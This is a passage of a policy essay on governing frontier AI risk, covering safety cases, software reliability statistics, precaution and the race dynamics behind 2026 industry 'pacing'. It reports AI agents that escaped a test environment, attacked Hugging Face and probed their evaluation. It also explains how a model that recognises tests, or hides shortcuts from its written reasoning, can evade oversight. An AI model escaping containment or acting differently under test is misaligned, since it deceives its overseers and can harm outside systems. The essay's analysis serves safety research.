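Gradualists have some good evidence against sudden jumps. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, it found that unauthorised messages between agents and the model's attempts to probe its surroundings had both become more common during the run. Somebody watching those measurements at the time could have seen the problem developing. Developers can also choose smaller steps, as OpenAI did when it postponed its largest reinforcement learning run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's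 chief executive, has called for slower development across the industry.

The evidence from training shows that this fault developed gradually, but other faults may not. Such evidence also helps only if the developer takes the measurements during training and is willing to stop because of them. OpenAI analysed the trend after the attack.

### Danger before release

The bomb physicists worried about the first test, not about the first use of the bomb in war. A safety review scheduled just before the military received the weapon would have come too late if Teller's fear had been correct. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar argument about AI. Companies and outside testers were concentrating on checks before public release, which suit a product that mainly endangers its customers, such as a car or a toy. METR argued that a powerful model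 can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in several ways:

- Somebody could steal it. The risk begins as soon as the model exists, and the company can't end it by stopping training or keeping the model off the market.
- An employee could misuse it, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing that the model exists.
- The model could pursue goals its developers didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. This could happen during internal use or even during training.

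Testing a model at release does little to prevent theft and nothing about harm the model has already done. METR considered such tests necessary but not sufficient. It pointed out that governments require strong security from scientists who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology long before anyone uses the results. It wanted AI developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and to secure their present models before building stronger ones. It also wanted them to disclose how they manage these risks and to protect whistleblowers.

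The events of 2026 strongly support this argument. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so a rule that took effect at release would never have covered it. One of the three Anthropic models that broke into outside systems in the cases disclosed in July wasn't meant for general release either. Chan told reporters in September that models inside AI companies often haven't been through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models.

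In the companies' defense, the attack happened during a safety evaluation, and OpenAI had left off safeguards to find out how dangerous the models were. A developer that never did so would know less about what it was releasing. But leaving them off makes the evaluation itself hazardous, like the flu experiments done to learn which viruses to fear. METR's recommendation to forecast abilities first would help, although developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. They therefore have to decide how strong the containment should be before they know the model's abilities.

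## Can a developer show in advance that a frontier model is safe?

A developer that has to choose its containment before it knows a model's abilities can't rely on experience to judge whether the model is safe. An objection-first rule would require it to show beforehand that the model is safe, and such a rule is workable only if somebody can answer the objections. Testing the model many times and counting the failures, the obvious way to answer them, can't settle the most serious ones. Software engineers explained why in the early 1990s, as airliners came to depend on computers.

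### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

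*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons the rule that an operation that has gone well 100 times in a row may still go wrong in up to 3 percent of cases.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Aviation regulators allow about one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets this standard, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to about 34 years.

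In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, whether testers could get around this problem by fixing each bug as it appeared, watching the failure rate fall, and extrapolating. In one of six experimental programs, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend held, the program would meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights once testers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

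Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why progress slows down. The faults that cause trouble most often show up first, and the ones left behind are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

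*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Any greater confidence has to be based on something other than the test.

Testing a language model is much cheaper than flying an aircraft. A developer could run three million conversations and, if none went wrong, put the failure rate below one in a million. But if people then held a billion conversations with the model, a rate just inside that bound would produce nearly 1,000 failures. That many rude answers may be tolerable, but not that many working instructions for a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that cheap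 computing had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about whether the test was trustworthy then mattered more than the number of trials.

### What aircraft manufacturers rely on instead

Aircraft manufacturers get most of their confidence from knowing how they built the system. They specify what it must do, break that down into requirements for each part, and check that the code traces back to those requirements. They also analyse possible failures and duplicate critical parts, as with the thrust reverser's two locks. Littlewood and Strigini add two habits from older branches of engineering, changing a working design as little as possible and keeping it simple.

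Duplication helps much less against mistakes in software. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that runs three programs, written by separate teams, and follows the majority. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the computer runs them once a second. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail together, the chance could be as high as one in 100. To find out which figure is closer, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

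Experiments give little reason to assume that separately written programs fail independently. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would by chance. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another should expect a similar problem, especially if it trained both on much the same data.

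A company's good record with earlier products is also weaker evidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed on its next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if it has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects and an observer knows nothing else. By this formula, a method that has succeeded ten times in a row still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh project.

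None of this demonstrates a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini described the official approach as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying the software by another method that is also inadequate. Some people called this a caricature, but *Design for Validation* quotes a British official in charge of avionics who conceded that his agency couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend so heavily on digital controls. The excellent record of airliners since then is good evidence for the engineering methods, but regulators didn't have that evidence when they certified the first aircraft, because it came from flying them.

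### Machine-learned parts in aircraft

Manufacturers cannot rely on some of their usual evidence of safety when a system uses a neural network. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that in ordinary engineering, a designer can justify each low-level requirement. But a network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can trace its thousands of numerical weights back to a requirement such as recognising a runway. Engineers may also be unable to list the ways the network could fail, which is the first step in the usual failure analysis. The FAA concludes that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems.

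The FAA suggests trying AI in experimental aircraft, small drones, and functions whose failure would have only minor effects before moving to more critical uses. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. Engineers can examine learned AI once, and again whenever they update it. For learning AI, they have to show that the learning process itself is safe, which the FAA regards as a matter for research.

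The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a similar view. At a conference in September, it said that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system, but that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". In June, it had proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to automation that may operate with no person present.

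The detailed industry standard is late. A joint American and European committee has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International (2025), the American partner, expected to publish it in June 2026. *WG-114*, the project page of the European partner, EUROCAE, still lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Regulators are being this careful about systems that mostly do one narrow job, and a frontier model is a much harder case. Its developer can't write a full specification for a model that people will use for almost anything, and the model may have a trillion weights instead of thousands. The developer also can't easily begin with minor functions, because a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities come together with its harmless ones.

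### The chance that the argument is wrong

When tests can't establish a very small probability, engineers have to calculate it, as Fouchier did for his flu laboratory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the disaster, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. The total probability is

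*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

The first term comes from the risk that the engineers calculated, and the second from whatever they got wrong.

Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers think there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, they put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the model causes a catastrophe is then one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the developer's figure. Refining the developer's calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the total. To bring the total down to even two in a billion, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in a million.

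The chance that a safety argument is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

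Particle physics provides an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that some assumption behind this figure is wrong must be vastly greater. The real risk may still be very small, but the figure is little help in estimating it.

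For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a mistake might just as well mean the true risk is lower. But if the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk has very little room to be lower. A more worrying objection is that any argument might be flawed, so no amount of work would ever be enough. Their answer is to look for a second, independent argument. If each argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But two teams of AI researchers who use the same tests and have the same ideas about how models work will probably share some mistakes, as the experiments with duplicate software suggest.

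The formula also suggests that a developer that can't make its argument much more reliable can still reduce the risk by limiting what would happen if the argument were wrong, for instance by keeping the model off the internet or giving it fewer permissions. In the example, if these limits made a catastrophe ten times less likely when the argument is wrong, the total risk would fall almost tenfold. Making the calculated figure ten times smaller would barely change the total.

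### Safety cases

In a **safety case**, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method spread to other industries after accidents made people doubt that following design rules was enough, since a company could obey every rule without asking whether its own plant was safe.

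Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers write safety cases before major decisions such as a release. The developer would write the case, an independent party would review it, and a board or a regulator would decide. They would treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinced them otherwise. A case has a scope (the system and the conditions of its use), objectives (what counts as safe enough), an argument that the system meets those objectives, and evidence for each step of the argument. The following fragment adapts the paper's sketch to the danger of biological weapons:

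| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model on the developer's servers, where software flags suspicious activity | A description of the system |
| Objective | The model has less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people | The four claims below |
| Claim 1 | The developer has found all the plausible routes to such an event, including biological weapons | A risk report that outsiders have checked |
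| Claim 2 | A model below a stated level of biological ability could not help enough to cause one | Consultation with named experts |
| Claim 3 | This model is below that level | Test results, and outside testers' attempts to get more out of the model |
| Claim 4 | Better tools and prompts won't take it above that level within a year | A forecast from past trends |

Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and don't claim such a case would be sufficient. But the sketch shows the method's main benefit, which is that a reviewer can attack each claim separately. A biologist might think the level in claim 2 is too high, while a tester might doubt that anyone had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

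A reviewer might also notice that the figure of one in 10 million isn't derived from any of the evidence. If there is a one in 100 chance that one of the claims is badly wrong, and the chance of a catastrophe would then be one in 1,000 each year, that alone makes the annual risk one in 100,000, which is 100 times the objective.

Claims 2 to 4 all mean that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Some developers can no longer say this about every danger. OpenAI gave up that argument for cyberattacks when it announced that its Astra model had crossed the company's highest threshold. A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make either argument reliably for much more dangerous systems. They also report that there is little empirical evidence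 that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, published their critique in March 2026. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. In most of the AI versions, researchers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence.

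An AI developer that followed this practice would record, for example, how it changed a model's training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and whether it had considered the risks of a new design whose reasoning would be harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that puts evidence under a claim about cyberattacks with no argument to connect the two. They warn that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what somebody has already decided to do.

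The Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, supports the critique's point about timing. The critique is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do mention that other industries start early and keep their cases up to date. It also can't supply the science needed to predict a model's behavior. An engine designer can calculate the stress on a fan blade before anyone makes it, but an AI developer could record every decision about its training data and still be unable to calculate what the model will do.

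### Why the evidence about AI models is weak

Test results predict how a system will behave in service only if the tests resemble service, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. They may not if the model can tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95 percent of tests. It will misbehave in only about one test in 2,000. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent, less than a third of the true figure. Running many more tests would reveal some failures, but would still suggest a rate of about one in 2,000. The concern has some basis in practice, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test worked.

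Developers can look for such behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but training might make this reasoning less informative. If a developer penalised a model every time it wrote about taking a shortcut, the model might learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose it used to take shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mention 30 of them, but now takes 35 and mentions five. A developer that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall of five-sixths and think it had nearly solved the problem, although the true number had fallen by only an eighth.

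Companies' claims are also often too imprecise for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't reliably stop it, are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. No company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

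Cotra, who works at METR, therefore thinks it is too early to focus on auditing safety cases. In Cotra's view, companies and outside investigators should first produce far more evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to form their own views. Companies could then learn from one another's methods, which they find hard to share privately, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate. Cotra has some stake in the proposal because METR carries out such investigations, but publication would also let people judge METR's work. Redactions like those Anthropic required in METR's October assessment are currently a serious obstacle to publishing enough evidence.

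Feakins and colleagues note a similar criticism from Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Supporters of safety cases can reply that a developer often discovers what evidence it lacks only when it tries to write the argument. That seems right, as long as the developer is free to conclude that the argument fails. If it has already announced a release date, its staff will be under pressure to find an argument that works.

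### Whether a demand for proof is a ban

If no developer can show that a frontier model is safe, builders can fairly object that requiring them to show it amounts to a ban. Taken literally, a demand for proof would ban almost everything, including airliners. No number of clean trials brings 3/*n* down to zero, and the formula from Ord and colleagues leaves some risk even when an argument concludes that a disaster is impossible.

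Supporters of objection-first rules reply that they want evidence that meets a stated standard and have never asked for certainty. This answers the objection as stated, but a standard can be so strict that it amounts to a ban. Suppose even a good safety argument for a frontier model has a one in 20 chance of being badly wrong, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, no such argument can show that the risk is below one in 2,000. A developer could meet a limit of one in 1,000, but not the limit of one in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for a widespread loss of control, however carefully it did the calculation.

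Under the *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule, a risk of one in 1,000 is acceptable only if the loss is less than 999 times the benefit. People who think the loss could include everyone alive will want a much lower risk, and at present no developer has the evidence to show that its models meet such a limit. For the most capable models, their standard therefore amounts to a ban until the science improves. They can defend it as a ban, but they shouldn't present it as a requirement that a diligent company could meet now.

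Safety standards can easily become stricter than the evidence can support, as an example from the nuclear industry shows. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that one system in a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands. The equivalent requirement 20 years earlier had been once in 10 million, and engineers' ability to check such figures hadn't improved to match.

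Builders also worry that anyone could stop a technology by imagining a large enough disaster, since even a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh an ordinary benefit. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions.

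*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals in the shuttle's boosters fail. They had no large statistical trials to support the warning. NASA launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. The paper argues that the numbers in such decisions are often imprecise and disputed, but that people have to use them because doing nothing is also a choice.

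The comparison is fair, but Boisjoly had more than an estimate of the odds. He could name the part that might fail and explain why, and engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights. An objection-first rule limited to specific, stated reasons for concern would have covered his warning, and it would exclude most made-up disasters. Many objections to frontier models now meet this standard, including the objection that agents may break out of their test environment, since some already have.

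Littlewood and Strigini considered what a regulator can honestly do when the available evidence can't meet the standard. It can refuse permission, let the system into service while admitting that it has only limited confidence in it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for the system's early years, and openly defend this as a political judgement about acceptable risk. They reject keeping the strict figure and stretching the technical evidence to fit it.

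They also urge engineers to choose designs that are easier to gather evidence about. AI developers can do this to some extent by keeping a model's reasoning readable and by asking permission for a more limited use. A company may be unable to show that a model is safe with internet access and the ability to launch training runs, but still have enough evidence to let the same model answer tax questions with no tools and with filters on its answers.

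## What waiting costs, and whether it works if rivals do not wait

A developer that can't yet show that its model is safe enough can narrow the model's use or wait for better evidence. Builders often combine two arguments against waiting. Anthropic's chief executive did so in September when he wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The loss of benefits would be a reason not to wait even if only one company in the world could build AI. Competition from rivals is a separate reason that would remain even if the delay itself did the public no harm, but an agreement among the rivals would remove it.

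### New drugs after 1962

The best evidence on lost benefits comes from medicine, because the United States once changed the default for the whole drug industry. Until 1962, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objected. Congress reversed this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Companies then had to wait for the agency's approval, which required controlled trials showing that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe.

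In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the change and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman predicted from the earlier years that the figure would have stayed at about 40 under the old law, so he attributed the whole fall to the new one. After allowing for the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

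That probably overstates the law's effect, since the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that the law still had a large effect, roughly doubling the cost of developing a drug.

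The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a review of drugs that had reached the market under the old law. By 1984, the agency had judged 3,443 of these products and found 1,051 ineffective. Peltzman had thought useless drugs were a fairly small problem. If nearly a third of the old products didn't work, the fall in the number of new drugs overstates what patients lost.

Estimates of lives lost to delay can also be wrong. The pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could badly damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about beta blockers, the class of drugs practolol belongs to, since others do save heart patients' lives.

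Some of the delay in approving drugs did not make them safer. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money so that it could decide sooner. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But the law also set deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

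### Why reactors became expensive

Nuclear reactors in the United States became so expensive that utilities almost stopped ordering them, and people still argue about how much of this regulators caused. The physicist Bernard Cohen made the largest claim, arguing in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. Regulators often changed the requirements during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and redo it while paying interest on their loans.

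Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) analyzed the costs item by item and found a smaller role for regulation. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Cohen's side can reply that builders needed some of the extra supervision to satisfy inspectors, so the effects of regulation and supervision are hard to separate.

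South Korea also regulates its reactors, yet Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that its construction costs fell as it repeatedly built similar designs. An objection-first rule therefore seems to add much less to costs when engineers know the standard before they start. AI projects lack this advantage because developers keep rewriting their own thresholds.

The consequences of not building a reactor include the harm done by whatever replaces it. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mainly because utilities would otherwise have burned coal. A regulator that considered only radiation would not count deaths from air pollution.

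### When precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned cases like these into a general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Suppose a rule forbids any course that might cause serious harm. It forbids building a reactor, which might melt down, and also leaving it unbuilt, because people will die from coal smoke. It forbids both selling a new drug and withholding it. Such a rule gives no guidance, and Sunstein thinks people believe otherwise only because they notice some risks, usually new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest. The Wingspread statement partly anticipates this objection by requiring people to examine the alternatives, including doing nothing, but it doesn't explain how to choose when every alternative is dangerous.

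One reply is to reserve the precautionary principle for irreversible ruin, and Sunstein accepts a version of it for catastrophes. Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) defend this narrower principle because people take risks repeatedly. If each of 1,000 steps has a one in 1,000 chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving them all is about 37 percent. If any step does end everything, nobody will be left to enjoy the gains from the earlier ones.

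We can roughly estimate this tradeoff for AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that 20 million more people would die if it were delayed by a year. If the AI might also kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of that by more than a quarter of a percentage point. That is a modest goal for a year of safety work. But if nobody used the year to work on safety, the risk would fall by less than that, and the 20 million people would still die.

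Sunstein's objection applies again if waiting could also end in ruin. Many people in the industry believe it could, because somebody less careful would build the system first.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each build a powerful model now or wait until it is safe. The model is worth 10. They split this evenly if both wait or both build, but a developer that builds alone takes all of it. If either of them builds now, there is some probability *p* of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each of them 40. The expected payoffs are:

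| | If *p* is 5 percent | If *p* is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 each | 5 each |
| One builds, one waits | Builder 7.5, waiter −2 | Builder 0, waiter −8 |
| Both build | 2.75 each | −4 each |

When the danger is 5 percent, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get 2.75, although they would have got 5 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

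At a danger of 20 percent, a developer that expects its rival to wait now prefers to wait too, because winning the race alone has become worse than sharing a safe prize. If it expects its rival to build, it still prefers to build. In this example, waiting is stable if each developer believes the probability that the other will wait is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. A developer with a waiting rival starts to prefer waiting when the danger *p* rises above 10 percent, the point where 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* equals 5.

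Evidence of danger can therefore make restraint easier if both sides believe it. If one developer puts the danger at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the optimist will build, and the pessimist, knowing this, will build too.

**Verification** lets each developer check whether the other is waiting. At 20 percent, that is enough to keep both waiting. At 5 percent they also need a threat, for instance that each will resume building as soon as it catches the other cheating. A developer that cheats then gets 7.5 if it succeeds and 2.75 if its rival catches it early. Cheating is therefore worse than waiting once the chance of early detection exceeds about 53 percent, so even inspections that often miss cheating could sustain an agreement. Inspectors would do better to report whether a company has kept to its limits than how close it is to finishing. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman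 (2016), teams that know more about one another's progress can take greater risks, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners.

Two reckless projects may be more dangerous than one, but in the game one developer's restraint is useless if the other builds. If one developer's waiting cut the danger from 20 percent to below 10, that developer would do better to wait even if its rival was certain to build. The developers also start level in the game, whereas a developer with a lead of several months can use some of that time for safety and still be ahead.

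### The companies turn to pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone, the problem in the table's left-hand column. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. A few days after publication, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

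Amodei went further on September 12 and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a badly aligned group could attempt. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

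Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Amodei calls this access the key step for verification and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

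The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and Amodei thinks it made little sense at the time. The models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models now misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

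This argument is persuasive about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also called for developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, which didn't require dangerous models. Amodei's second step is much the same, proposed three years later with less time left to do it.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

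OpenAI had already paused some training after each of the two escapes described earlier. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on the first pause in August. Anthropic delayed training without such an incident. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

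Anthropic's six-week delay is a substantial concession because leads in AI are short. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The delay could therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical lead over China. It shows that a company could wait at least six weeks despite the competition, but not that it could wait indefinitely.

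### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspected that the companies were acting out of self-interest. Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to sell shares to the public, and analysts told the Associated Press that their warnings seemed designed to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" that would help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained instead that talk of extinction distracts from AI that already helps armies kill people.

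The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and objected to letting its chief executive set the pace. The leading company does gain if everybody slows down together, because it keeps its lead.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. A share price can jump for other reasons, especially less than two weeks after a company goes public, but the rise makes it hard to present the delay as a painful sacrifice. A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this shows that the warnings are false. The objections about escaping agents also rest on logs that outsiders have examined.

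### Antitrust law and joint restraint

On September 18, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the public agreement the companies' leaders made six days earlier was an illegal deal among competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so on its own.

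If they are right, the law lets a company wait alone, which in a prisoner's dilemma leaves it worse off if its rivals don't wait, but forbids the private promise between companies that would make waiting stable. A good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The AI companies can still argue that saying "I agree" in public isn't a contract to do anything.

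Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A legal requirement would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would impose such a requirement.

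The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", so the accord does little for a company that wants its rivals to slow down.

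### Whether China would wait

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out China. Amodei's first essay also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

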